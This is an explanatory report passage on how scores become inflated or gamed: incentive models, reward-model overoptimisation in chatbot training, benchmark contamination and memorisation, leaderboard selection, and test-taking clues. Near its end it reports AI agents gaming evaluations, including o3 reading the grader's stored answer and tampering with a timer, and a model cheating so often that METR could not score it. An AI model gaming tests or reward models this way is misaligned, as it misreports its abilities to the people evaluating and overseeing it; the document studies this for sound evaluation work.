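A measure can also mislead when it covers everything that matters but weights the parts wrongly. Baker's *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement* (1992) showed that pay based on something other than the employer's real aim generally falls short of the ideal, even if the worker does not mind risk. Baker's *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (2002) describes a performance measure by its risk, which is how much it moves for reasons outside the worker's control, and its distortion, which is how much it rewards the wrong mix of work.

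An invented example shows the harm that distortion does. A pupil puts effort *x* into the subject and *y* into test tricks. The total burden of this effort is (*x*² + *y*²)/2, so each extra bit is more tiring than the last. The score is *M* = *x* + 2*y*, because tricks raise it twice as fast as study. The real value is *V* = *x* + 0.2*y*, because tricks teach the pupil only a little. Somebody pays the pupil *b* for each point of *M*.

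The pupil studies until the cost of a little more study, *x*, equals the reward for it, *b*. The reward for tricks is 2*b*, so *x* = *b* and *y* = 2*b*. This gives a real value of *V* = *b* + 0.4*b* = 1.4*b* and a cost of (*b*² + 4*b*²)/2 = 2.5*b*².

| Pay per point (*b*) | Score (*M*) | Real value (*V*) | Cost of effort | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 0.70 | 0.196 | 0.049 | 0.147 |
| 0.28 | 1.40 | 0.392 | 0.196 | 0.196 |
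| 0.56 | 2.80 | 0.784 | 0.784 | 0 |
| 1.00 | 5.00 | 1.400 | 2.500 | −1.100 |

Net value peaks at 0.196, when *b* = 0.28. A tutor who could watch the pupil and direct the effort would choose *x* = 1 and *y* = 0.2, for a net value of 0.52. Even at the best rate, paying by the score achieves only about 38% of that.

That ratio is the square of the cosine of the angle between two arrows. The score's arrow goes 1 along for study and 2 up for tricks, and the real value's arrow goes 1 along and 0.2 up. The angle between them is about 52 degrees, which has a cosine of 0.61, and the square of that is 0.38. With this kind of cost, the same rule holds for any pair of weightings. If the arrows point the same way, the score is as good as the target itself, and if they are at right angles, no rate of pay does any good. The arrows represent Koretz's test weights and inference weights, and the angle between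 them determines how much value is lost.

Stronger pressure can be worthwhile when a test is harder to game. If tricks raised the score only as fast as study does, so that *M* = *x* + *y*, the best rate of reward would rise from 0.28 to 0.6, and the net value would rise from 0.196 to 0.36, about 69% of the maximum.

The real value, *V*, never falls in the table. The pupil paid 1.00 per point learns more than the one paid 0.28, but also puts exhausting effort into tricks. Learning would fall only if the tricks did damage or took time from study. If each unit of effort on tricks destroyed more than half a unit of value, any pay per point would lower *V*. Something like this happened at the American bank Wells Fargo, another of Holmström's examples. The bank pressed branch managers to sell more products to each customer and measured their performance daily, and some managers opened accounts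 without the customers' knowledge. The accounts brought in about $2.6 million, but the bank paid $185 million in penalties, and Holmström thinks the damage to its reputation cost far more.

Competition for time can do the same. Suppose the pupil has one unit of time and would spend all of it on study without any reward. If the score is rewarded at all, the pupil spends all of that time on tricks instead, because they earn twice as much, and the real value drops from 1 to 0.2. This is the same as the builder's problem. Whether pressure only wastes effort or also reduces real value depends largely on whether the tricks take spare effort or effort that would have gone into study.

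### How a scoring rule can make study pay

The pupil in the worked case has a single score, but schools usually have several. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, ask when a better way of combining scores would make honest work the best choice. In their main example, a teacher sees a pupil's exam and homework marks but not how the pupil earned them. Studying raises both marks, cheating raises only the exam mark, and copying answers from the internet raises only the homework mark.

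Suppose an hour of study adds 2 points to each mark, while an hour of cheating adds 3 to the exam and an hour of copying adds 3 to the homework. If only one mark counted, dishonesty would raise the grade faster than study. If the two marks count equally, an hour of study adds 2 points to the average and an hour of cheating or copying adds only 1.5, so a pupil who cares only about the grade will study. If marks rise in proportion to effort, the same is true for any exam weight between one-third and two-thirds. If the exam counts for 80%, an hour of cheating adds 2.4 points to the grade, more than an hour of study.

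Now suppose an hour of study adds only 1 point to each mark. The pupil can replace it with 20 minutes of cheating and 20 minutes of copying, get the same marks, and use the remaining 20 minutes to push them higher. No weighting can prevent this. The condition that separates the two cases is

(study's effect on the exam ÷ cheating's effect on it) + (study's effect on homework ÷ copying's effect on it) ≥ 1.

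The left side is 4/3 in the first case and 2/3 in the second.

Kleinberg and Raghavan prove more generally that a weighted sum of marks can get pupils to choose the activities the teacher wants if any rule that rewards higher marks can. This holds for any number of activities and marks. So a teacher who has found that no weighted sum works can stop looking for a more complicated formula and change the exam or the homework instead. How much time pupils have and how quickly their efforts bring diminishing returns affect which weights work, but not whether a suitable rule exists.

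The proof assumes that pupils always find their best strategy and that the teacher knows how effort turns into marks. Neither assumption is very realistic. A later paper, *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025), studies people who are unsure how the scoring works or how one measured quality affects another. It also finds that a suitable scoring rule can be hard to compute even when everyone has full information.

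Oliver Braganza, a neuroscientist who studies such failures, similarly says in the University of Bonn's *What do peacock's feathers have to do with test scores in education?* (2023) that combining several measures is almost always useful, particularly if they capture different aspects of the goal. But people then neglect something that none of the measures covers, managers add another measure, and in hospitals the paperwork grows until staff have less time for patients. Kleinberg and Raghavan's condition helps in choosing which measures to add. For a second exam to be useful, studying must raise its scores and the tricks that work on the first exam must not. Making the questions look different is not enough.

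### What happens when training pushes on a learned reward

Researchers can test some of this more exactly on AI models than on pupils. To train a chatbot, developers commonly ask people which of two answers they prefer, train a *reward model* to predict those preferences, and then train the chatbot to write answers that the reward model scores highly. The reward model is a measure of the real target, people's actual preferences. Gao and colleagues wanted to know how far a developer can train a chatbot to raise its reward model score before its answers get worse.

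The researchers could not afford to have people judge enough answers, so they used a large reward model instead and treated its scores as the truth. This "gold" model had 6 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. They used it to compare 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on most of the results. Finally, they optimised language models from the GPT-3 family against each proxy and used the gold model as an audit test.

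They optimised in two ways. In *best-of-n*, the language model writes *n* answers and the proxy selects the one it scores highest. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself. With both methods, the proxy's score kept going up, while the gold score went up at first and then came down.

To describe the curve, the researchers measured how far the optimised model's answers had moved from those of the original model. The usual yardstick is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two models would give every answer with the same probability. For best-of-*n* it is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. Writing *d* for its square root, they found that the gold score *R*, counted from the starting point, followed

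*R* = *d*(α − β*d*) for best-of-*n*, and *R* = *d*(α − β log *d*) for reinforcement learning.

α mainly determines how fast quality improves at first, and β how fast the harm from further optimization grows. In best-of-*n*, quality peaks at *d* = α/2β and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the peak is at *d* = 2, which corresponds to picking the best of about 150 answers. The researchers chose the best-of-*n* formula after seeing results only up to *n* = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to *n* = 60,000.

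Larger proxies had a smaller β, so they could be optimized harder before the gold score fell. Training proxies on more comparisons also helped, though those trained on fewer than about 2,000 did little better than guessing. The one larger language model tested reached its peak gold score at almost the same distance from the original model as the smaller one, although the researchers had expected it to exploit the proxy faster. Penalizing that distance, a common precaution, had the same effect on the gold score as stopping the training early. The researchers warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

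Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to extremal failure, because simple noise could not have made the gold score fall. As training continues, the language model's answers become less like those the proxy learned from, so retraining the proxy on fresh answers should help. If the developer does this *k* times in equal steps, the paper's formula for reinforcement learning predicts an extra gain of β*d* log *k*, provided α and β stay the same between rounds. Gao and colleagues did not test this prediction.

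The gold model is also only a stand-in. People sometimes prefer an answer that merely looks right, and the experiment could not detect that kind of error because it took the gold model's judgements as correct.

Some newer methods train the chatbot directly on people's preferences, with no separate reward model to exploit. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that these methods also over-optimise, and that the 2022 formula for reinforcement learning fits them when GPT-4's judgements replace the gold score. In its experiments, correcting for answer length did not solve the problem and may have made it worse, so length was evidently not the only cue the models had learned to exploit.

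The 2022 experiments left open how the peak depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found that the greatest possible gain grows roughly as

√min(log *M*, *K*),

where *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* the KL divergence that the developer allows. The reasoning behind it resembles the earlier example of hiring the luckiest of 100 applicants. A set of *M* comparisons covers at most 2*M* answers, and the best of 2*M* random draws from a bell curve improves only very slowly as *M* grows. In the simplest version of the formula, going from 600 comparisons to 360,000 raises the ceiling by a factor of about 1.4. Developers should therefore increase *K* in step with log *M*. If they allow less they waste information, and if they allow more they risk over-optimising.

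Aouad and colleagues tested the data half of the formula with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. That half explained between 95% and 99% of the variation in peak quality. For the smallest proxy, a formula with plain log *M* did about as well, so the square root is less certain than the finding that peak quality grows slowly with *M*.

Their proof also helps explain why quality falls. In the proof, the proxy scores each answer at its true expected quality, given the comparisons, so optimising against it eventually stops helping but never does harm. Optimising against real reward models does harm because they give confident but wrong scores to answers unlike those in their training data. More cautious scoring should reduce the damage, and Aouad and colleagues cite earlier work in which pessimistic scoring, or combining several reward models, reduced it.

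### When more pressure still helps

The worked case and the best-of-*n* experiments both produce a parabola, but the curves represent different things. In the worked case, the pupil keeps learning but the burden of effort comes to outweigh the benefit, whereas in the experiments the answers themselves get worse. Using tricks does not tire a language model, which is one reason training it is not like paying a worker.

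On either curve, half the optimal pressure gives three-quarters of the maximum gain. With the invented values of α and β above, picking the best of about six answers gives three-quarters of the gain from picking the best of 150. A developer or school that is unsure where the peak is can therefore stop well short of it and lose fairly little.

Only an audit test can show when to stop, because the score itself keeps rising past the peak. It rises in a straight line throughout the worked table, and the proxy's score kept climbing while the gold score fell.

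The models also imply that an exam with some unfamiliar questions, like the one in Andhra Pradesh, can support stronger incentives than a predictable one. The case for paying nothing for test scores is strongest when untested work is very important, competes with tested work for the same hours, and is something people would do anyway.

All of these models hold something fixed that may change under pressure. Kleinberg and Raghavan start from a known list of activities, and the worked case assumes that tricks always raise the score by 2 per unit of effort. But pupils and teachers discover new tricks, and they look harder when the incentive is stronger. If someone finds a trick that raises the score by 4 per unit of effort and teaches no more than the old one, the best rate of pay in the worked case drops from 0.28 to about 0.11. A school that kept paying 0.28 would then do more harm than good.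 Gao and colleagues similarly warn that their formulas may fail once AI models are capable enough to manipulate the reward model on purpose.

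## Are machine-learning benchmark scores inflated in the same way?

Machine-learning researchers have competed on the same few benchmarks for years at a time, so scores have had many opportunities to become inflated. Developers may repeatedly tune their systems against one test set, train on its questions, train on large amounts of similar material, or publish only their best results. Audit tests suggest that repeated tuning did surprisingly little harm, whereas leaked questions have badly distorted some recent scores, particularly in programming.

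### A decade of tuning on the same pictures

ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs that researchers use to test whether a program can name what is in a picture. By the late 2010s, researchers had spent almost ten years adjusting programs and checking the results on the same images. Any adjustment that raised the score might have worked only on those photographs.

To find out, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a second ImageNet test set in the same way as the first (*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, 2019). They took 10,000 photographs from Flickr, the source of the originals, uploaded at around the same time, and asked crowd workers to pick out those that showed the right object. They also made a new test set for CIFAR-10, a benchmark of much smaller pictures.

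Every model did worse on the new pictures, by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. The best ImageNet model's accuracy fell from 83% to 72%. The researchers estimated that the drop on ImageNet equaled about five years of progress.

This looks like score inflation, but the ranking of the models hardly changed. If tuning were to blame, the newest models should have lost the most, because they came at the end of the longest run of tuning. In fact the more accurate models tended to lose slightly less. On ImageNet, the results closely followed

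new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2,

with both accuracies in per cent. Two models that scored 70% and 80% on the old pictures would score about 57.5% and 68.6% on the new ones, so a ten-point lead became an eleven-point lead.

Recht and colleagues think the new photographs were simply a little harder. They had recorded what share of the crowd workers picked each photograph, and when they filled the test with the ones picked most often, average accuracy was 2 points higher than on the original test. Average accuracy differed by 14 points between that version and the main one, although both contained correctly labelled photographs from the same pool.

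An audit test can therefore show a large drop where there is no inflation. Koretz's team guarded against this in 1991 by first trying their new test in other districts. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that the problem also affects programming tests, where a large gap can remain even after the two sets of tasks have passed formal matching checks.

The ImageNet study does not rule out that tuning inflated every model's score by about the same amount, since that would change neither the ranking nor the slope. Ruling it out requires a test set that was split at the start, with one part kept hidden.

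Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning contests, routinely splits its test data in two. Entrants see their scores on the public part, and the private part decides the final ranking. *The Ladder* (2015) examined a contest on judging photo quality that drew 1,785 valid submissions. Among the top 50, errors were generally slightly larger on the public part, whereas overfitting would have made them smaller. The public part apparently happened to contain more hard examples.

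Some entrants do overfit. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) reports that in a contest on detecting the Higgs boson, Luboš Motl's team led the public ranking but finished eighth on the private one, after adjusting its settings semi-automatically to raise its public score. *MLE-bench* (2024) found that submissions sometimes overfit the public rankings, so it uses the private ones to compare AI agents with human Kaggle entrants.

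Recht and colleagues offer two explanations for why so much tuning did so little damage on ImageNet. The first is that researchers mostly build on methods that set a new record, which may unintentionally limit what they learn from the test set. Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt designed a competition scoring system, the Ladder, that uses a similar rule to limit what entrants can learn. The second is that the models were too alike. They trained on the same pictures by similar methods, and on CIFAR-10 many of them made the same mistakes. Picking the highest scorer of 100 models inflates the score very little if all 100 give nearly the same answers. The ImageNet experiments could not distinguish between the two explanations.

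### New arithmetic problems for language models

Neither explanation helps when a model has seen the test questions themselves. This may have happened with GSM8k, a set of school arithmetic problems that has been public since 2021. To check, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) created an audit test called GSM1k, described in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. They paid people to write 1,205 new problems in the same style and kept them private.

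The researchers took more care to match difficulty than is usual in such studies. The new problems matched the old in the number of steps and the size of the answers. People who tried to spot one new problem among four old ones succeeded 22% of the time, when guessing would give 20%. Others, given 15 minutes to solve as many problems as they could, averaged 4.4 new ones or 4.1 old ones. Two older models that had not trained on GSM8k did about equally well on both sets.

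The drop in scores mentioned earlier, of up to 8%, appeared at almost every size of the Phi and Mistral models, but the strongest models of the time, including GPT-4, Claude and Gemini, showed little or none. Zhang and colleagues think a strong enough model learns to do the arithmetic whether or not it has seen the questions. Even Phi-2, which lost 6%, solved more than half of the new problems. The developers of the strongest models may also have cleaned their training data more carefully, but the researchers doubt that this is the main reason, because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a gap and the company is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone.

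Memorised questions explain only part of the gap. A model tends to give a higher probability to the exact wording of a passage it has seen. Models that gave the wording of GSM8k a higher probability tended to have larger gaps, but the correlation was only 0.36. One of the most overfit models gave the test questions a fairly low probability, and the Llemma models had almost no gap even though their public training data contain a few GSM8k problems. Zhang and colleagues suggest that some developers trained on similar problems, or released whichever version of a model scored best on the benchmark.

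### What a leaked question is worth

Researchers have also planted test questions in training data on purpose. For *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026), they trained small models on text that contained between zero and 3,162 copies of MATH, a set of 5,000 competition problems. The copies raised the models' scores on those problems. The entire gain vanished when the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, which means the models had learned only the test items, as the applicants had learned only the 40 words.

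A few copies of a benchmark's questions in the training data may not inflate a model's score for long. In *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination* (2026), researchers added five copies of the test questions early in a model's training. Its score jumped, then fell back to the level of an uncontaminated model as training continued on other text. Finding a benchmark's questions in a model's training data is therefore weak evidence that its score is inflated.

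Contamination may also leave rankings mostly unchanged. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, compared 47 public models on the original wording of four benchmarks and on paraphrases. The two rankings were almost identical (correlation 0.997), and no model moved more than three places. Their method can detect contamination, since two models that other researchers had deliberately trained on the GSM8k test questions fell 10 and 17 places. They conclude that contamination had raised most public models' scores by similar amounts.

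Those were older models, from the generation of Llama 2 and Llama 3, and contamination no longer looks so even. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested four recent *base models*, which are trained to predict text but not further trained as assistants. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and one test question, then let it keep writing after it had answered. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out the next questions in the test, in order and with their answers, and reproduced a misspelling of "example". Across all its outputs, it reproduced 96% of HumanEval, a programming benchmark, and 80% of GSM8k.

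The researchers then rescored the models, marking every recited question as wrong. ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks dropped from 85.2 to 68.6, which took it from first place to last. Xiaomi's model lost 5.0 points, and those from DeepSeek and Tencent lost 1.5 and 1.3. The rescoring is harsh. It left ERNIE with under 4% on HumanEval, although the model could surely have solved some of the recited problems without having memorized them. It also misses any question that a model remembers only loosely. The rescoring therefore doesn't establish ERNIE's true rank, but it does make ERNIE's original lead very weak evidence that it is better than the other three models.

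### The end of SWE-bench Verified

The best-documented case is SWE-bench Verified, for a time the standard test of AI programming. It consists of 500 real bugs from open-source software projects. The model gets a description of the bug and the project's code from before the fix, and hidden tests check the model's fix. The original fixes are public, and AI developers commonly train models on the same projects.

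Liang, Garg and Moghaddam (2025), in *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, asked models to name the faulty file without letting them see the project. According to *Cross-Context Verification* (2026), the models were right up to 76% of the time on the benchmark and at most 53% of the time on material from outside it.

In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting its scores on the benchmark, for reasons given in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). The company had used GPT-5 to question its own GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about each task. All three could reproduce parts of the original code fixes or task descriptions. When given only the ID of one task, Gemini reproduced its description and the exact change to the code.

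OpenAI also found that many of the hidden tests were faulty. Engineers reviewed 138 tasks that an earlier model, o3, had not solved consistently, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. One test required a function with a particular name that the description never mentioned. Such flaws lower the score of a model that works only from the description, but a model that has memorized the original fix may use the right name. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. On one of them, it correctly recalled in its chain of thought that a later version of the software had introduced the option the hidden tests required.

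About 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark, are flawed, so a model that hasn't memorized the answers would struggle to score much above 84%. The best published score had reached 80.9%, up from 74.9% six months before. This close to 84%, a higher score may well reflect more memorized answers rather than greater ability.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, disguised the projects to estimate how much familiarity with them raises scores. They renamed files and functions throughout, reordered the code and rewrote parts of it, without changing what the software did. DeepSeek-v4-Flash's score fell from 72.8% to 66.8%, and GPT-5.4-mini's from 46.8% to 35.6%. Renaming caused most of the drop, while rewording the description of the fault caused almost none. On one task, the agent took 217 steps instead of 37 to reach the same repair.

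The disguise might lower scores just by making the tasks harder. To check, Chen and colleagues disguised 110 tasks that were newer than GPT-5.4-mini, and the model solved 19 (17.27%) both with and without the disguise. If the disguise had lowered its score by about a quarter, as it did on the older tasks, the model would have solved 14 or 15. The result is reassuring, but it rests on a handful of tasks and one model. Not all of the drop on the older tasks is inflation, either, because a model that knows the layout of a popular project is more useful to the people who run it, just as a programmer with that knowledge would be.

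Some newer models have memorized even more. *E2E-SWE* (2026) asks agents to build whole programs from a specification and measures how much of their code matches the original program in runs of 12 tokens (short pieces of text). The overlap exceeded 50% on 24 to 30 tasks for Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Opus 4.8, but on none for eight other models. The security vendor Endor Labs asked Fable 5 to repair 200 security flaws. Compagna (2026), in *Claude Fable 5*, reports that the model reproduced a memorized repair in 33 cases. One of these repairs included the flaw's official catalogue number, which appeared nowhere in the task or the code. Fable 5 also made four repairs that no earlier model had managed, and Compagna thinks those were probably genuine.

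Not every programming benchmark has this problem. *SWE Atlas* (2026) compared agents' successful solutions to its own tasks with the original solutions and found little resemblance. It also notes that Anthropic now screens SWE-bench problems for signs of memorisation and excludes the suspect ones from its headline scores.

OpenAI at first told developers to switch to a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, on which the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. It withdrew that advice in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after estimating that about 30% of the tasks were broken. Some tasks rejected correct repairs, which lowers scores, and others accepted incomplete ones, which raises them. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* adds that the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark after finding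 that some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

### Training for the kind of task

A developer can prepare a model for a test without using any of the test questions, for example by training it on thousands of similar multiple-choice questions. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues studied how this affects comparisons between models. Newer models scored higher on MMLU than older ones trained with the same amount of computing power, which may have been because they were better models or because they had more practice at that kind of question.

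An audit test would help little, because practice at multiple-choice questions also raises scores on new multiple-choice questions. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues instead gave every model the same preparation before testing it, and the newer models' advantage disappeared. On MMLU, old and new models then followed the same curve relating accuracy to computing power.

The correction also weakened the evidence for *emergence*, the apparently sudden arrival of an ability once models reach a certain size. Small models had scored poorly on MMLU, and larger ones abruptly did well. When all the models were equally prepared, accuracy began to rise at much smaller sizes, and Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues report that cases of emergence largely vanished. Like a child who has never seen a multiple-choice paper, the small models had probably scored poorly partly because of the format.

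Practice of this kind did make the newer models better at answering exam questions, but it was a mistake to conclude that their designers had found a more efficient way to build models in general. Outsiders can apply the correction only to models they can train further.

Programming agents may have had a lot of this practice. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* compared 89 coding tasks from a familiar benchmark with versions whose requirements or starting code had changed slightly. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's score fell from 75.8% to 62.5% on the changed versions, and the score of Kimi-K3.1-Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. The changed tasks may have been harder, so these drops are weaker evidence than those Chen and colleagues found. But Kimi had apparently seen more than similar tasks. One task in another benchmark asked for a harmony in the style of Bach. When the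 researchers told Kimi to list its instructions, it gave the four vocal ranges that the hidden test checked, even though the instructions had not mentioned any.

### Publishing the best of ten

A score can mislead even if nothing was wrong with the training. Chatbot Arena ranks models by public vote. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes how a user types a request, two unnamed models reply, and the user picks the better answer. The votes produce a rating like those used for chess players.

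*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that the Arena let a small group of companies privately test several versions of a model and publish only their preferred version's score. Meta, Google and Amazon were among the main beneficiaries. In a simulation, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points, enough for a model to win 64% of contests against a previously equal rival. The researchers also entered their own models and showed that a developer could gain from several entries even when the models were identical.

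The 100-point gain is inflation only to the extent that it comes from luck. Suppose each of the ten versions gets 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents. Chance then moves a rating by about 6 points either way, and the luckiest of ten identical models will be rated about 10 points too high. For luck alone to produce a 100-point gain, each version would need to have only about 30 votes. Most of the gain must therefore come from real differences between the versions, and voters do prefer the winner. Choosing the best version is ordinary product development, and if the company releases that version, its published score is roughly right. The score is still unfair to a rival that had only one attempt, and voters' taste may be a poor guide to what makes a model useful.

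The Arena is one case among many. *Questionable Practices in Machine Learning* (Leech, Vazquez and colleagues, 2024) lists 44 ways to make a model look better than it is. When Google launched Gemini, it compared Gemini's score from a majority vote over 32 answers with GPT-4 Turbo's score without voting. A developer can also train the same model many times from different random starting points and keep only the best result. The paper does not estimate how common these practices are.

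### How the sizes compare

Few machine-learning models seem to have scores as inflated as those in Kentucky, where none of the early gain in reading and about a quarter of the gain in mathematics appeared on the audit test.

| Model and benchmark | Original score | Score after the check | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best ImageNet model, new photographs | 82.9 | 72.2 | 13% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash, disguised SWE-bench Verified | 72.8 | 66.8 | 8% |
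| GPT-5.4-mini, disguised SWE-bench Verified | 46.8 | 35.6 | 24% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base, recited answers marked wrong | 78.0 | 76.5 | 2% |
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, recited answers marked wrong | 85.2 | 68.6 | 20% |

However, this comparison makes the models look better than it should. The Kentucky figures cover a change over two years, whereas those in the table cover everything a model can do, including abilities that nobody doubts. It would be fairer to compare Kentucky with the improvement from one generation of models to the next. On ImageNet, all of that improvement was real, since each extra point on the old photographs came with slightly more than a point on the new ones. On MMLU, much of the apparent gain in newer models' efficiency came from preparing them for the test.

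Scores on SWE-bench Verified rose by 6 points in the last six months before OpenAI stopped using it. Every model that Chen and colleagues tested gained at least that much from familiarity with the projects, so the newest models could have scored higher without becoming better programmers. The larger earlier rise is much harder to attribute to familiarity, because DeepSeek-v4-Flash still repaired two-thirds of the faults after the researchers renamed almost everything in the code.

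## How do test-takers exploit the format and the scoring?

A test-taker can gain marks from the wording of the questions or from a weakness in the scoring. Students have long gained a few marks this way on multiple-choice tests, and early language models gained many. Today's AI agents, which carry out long tasks by running programs and using other tools, can sometimes access the stored answers or the program that marks their work. In June 2026 METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, could not settle on a score for one of OpenAI's models because the model cheated so often.

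### Clues in the questions

The educational researchers Millman, Bishop and Ebel published the standard analysis of *test-wiseness* in 1965. They defined it as the capacity to use "the characteristics and format of a test" to get a higher score, regardless of how well the person knows the subject (quoted in Utami and Sari, *Test Wiseness*, 2015). Some of the skills they listed work on any exam, such as budgeting time, checking for mistakes and knowing when a guess is worthwhile, while others depend on the habits of whoever wrote the questions.

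Some of these skills make a score more accurate, as a little coaching on an unfamiliar format does. Utami and Sari also quote a 1971 definition by Oakland and Weilert, who describe test-wiseness as what a person needs to get a score that matches their ability. But a student who spots the answer from a clue in the wording gets a higher score than their ability warrants.

*A practical discussion to avoid common pitfalls when constructing multiple choice questions*, a guide for medical examiners, gives examples of clues that help students guess the answer. One question asks what the easiest way to get an update on medical information "is", and the options are books, medical journals, guidelines, the internet and newspapers. Only "the internet" is singular, so only it fits the grammar. Question writers tend to take more care over the right answer, and mistakes in the other options reveal that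 they are wrong. Another question describes a patient and asks what a blood test will show. Three of the five options are low, high and normal blood sugar. One of those three must be true, so a student who knows no medicine can ignore the other two options and guess with a one-in-three chance instead of one in five.

Clues like these are common. *The impact of item-writing flaws and item complexity on examination item difficulty* examined 1,925 questions from 46 university exams and found grammatical clues in 15% of the multiple-choice ones. The right answer was the longest in 21%, which is about what chance would produce with five options. In Spain's 2009 entrance exam for specialist medical training, the right answer was most often option 3 or 4, according to *Technical flaws in multiple-choice questions in the access exam to medical specialties*. The imbalance disappeared the next year,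 and the share of questions with clues of any kind later settled at about 20%.

### Reading questions without the passage

Katz, Lautenschlager and colleagues (1990), in *Answering reading comprehension items without passages on the SAT*, looked for clues in a much more carefully made exam. In two experiments, they gave 197 college students SAT reading questions without the passages. Each question had five options, so blind guessing would get 20% right, and the students scored well above that. Those who did best tended to have high scores on the verbal half of the real SAT, and questions that were hard without the passages tended to be hard with them too. Katz and colleagues concluded that the scores depended substantially on something other than understanding the passages. In a later study, which Sorrells and Britton describe in *An Improved Measure Of Reading Skill* (1997), students without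 passages favoured the right answer on more than 60% of the questions.

Shortly before the College Board introduced a revised SAT, Powers and Wilson (1993), in *Passage Dependence of the New SAT Reading Comprehension Questions*, gave its new reading questions, without the passages, to able students in eight schools. Education Week reported that the 350 students did better than chance but worse than 10,000 who had taken the full test. Asked how they had chosen their answers, the students mostly said they had picked ones that were consistent with the other questions, or had worked out the theme of the missing passage from the whole set. For example, if three questions mention an explorer's regrets, "triumphant" is unlikely to describe the explorer's tone in the fourth. These two methods also worked better than the others the students tried.

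Roy Freedle and Irene Kostin, of the organisation that wrote the test, thought its critics had drawn the wrong conclusion. They studied what made questions difficult for students who did have the passage. Of the eight features that mattered, seven concerned the passage or its overlap with the question, and one concerned the question alone. In *Construct Validity of the Scholastic Assessment Test* (1996), they also showed that people guess better when there are more questions about a missing passage, because they can pool the clues to find a common theme. They argued that this is similar to what people do when they read.

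Katz's experiment shows that a student can answer many of the questions without reading the passage. It doesn't show that students do so in the real exam, where they have the passage in front of them and reading it is usually easier than reconstructing it. So the SAT may have measured reading reasonably well for most test-takers. But a good score doesn't prove that a student read the passage, and the revision didn't fix that. In *Answering Reading Comprehension Items without the Passages on the SAT–I*, researchers repeated the experiment on the new exam and judged more than 60% of its questions flawed.

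### The same experiment on machines

Computer scientists later ran almost the same experiment on programs. In one common test of language understanding, the program reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Gururangan and colleagues (*Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, 2018) gave a simple program only the second sentence. Guessing would have got about a third of the answers right, but the program got 67% on one large benchmark and 53% on another.

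The clues came from the paid workers who wrote the second sentences. The benchmarks' makers had shown them the first sentence and asked for a second sentence of each kind. The easiest way to contradict "A man is playing a guitar" is to write that nobody is playing anything, so the program learned that "nobody" and "never" usually meant a contradiction. Exam writers who take little care over the wrong answers leave clues for much the same reason.

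Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), in *Artifacts or Abduction*, gave language models the answer options from multiple-choice benchmarks, including MMLU, without the questions. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and benchmark, the model did better than it would have by always choosing the most common answer, in one case by 33 percentage points. Memorised questions did not fully explain this. The models could sometimes work out the question from the options, as the students had done with their missing passages.

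Machine-learning researchers call a clue of this kind a *shortcut*, meaning one that predicts the right answer in the test data but not in general. A held-out test set from the same source as the training data won't reveal a shortcut, because the shortcut works there too. Zech and colleagues (2018) give a medical example in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*. They trained a program on X-rays from two American hospitals. About 34% of the X-rays from one hospital showed pneumonia, but only about 1% of those from the other. A similar program could tell almost perfectly which hospital an X-ray came from, so the first program could do well partly by recognising the hospital.

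The program's score was how often it would rate an X-ray with pneumonia as more suspicious than one without, so guessing at random would score 0.5. The program scored 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two hospitals and 0.815 on X-rays from a third. Rating every X-ray from one of the first two hospitals as more suspicious than any from the other, without looking at the lungs, would have scored 0.861 on the first test. Differences in equipment and patients may account for some of the drop at the third hospital, but 0.931 was clearly a poor guide to how well the program could read an X-ray.

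Those programs are now outdated. The best models of 2026 answer nearly every question on tests like MMLU correctly when they can see the questions, so clues in the options can add little to their scores. Developers have moved on to tests in which an agent works on a computer for hours, and these can be exploited in other ways.

### Agents that go after the marking

An agent that tampers with the marking is more like the Chicago teachers who altered answer sheets than a test-wise student. A June 2025 METR report, which Kokotajlo (2025) reposted as *METR's Observations of Reward Hacking in Recent Frontier Models*, describes many cases involving OpenAI's o3 model. In one task, o3 had to write a faster version of a program. Its code found the correct answer that the marking program had already computed, returned it and tampered with the timer, so it seemed to finish almost instantly.

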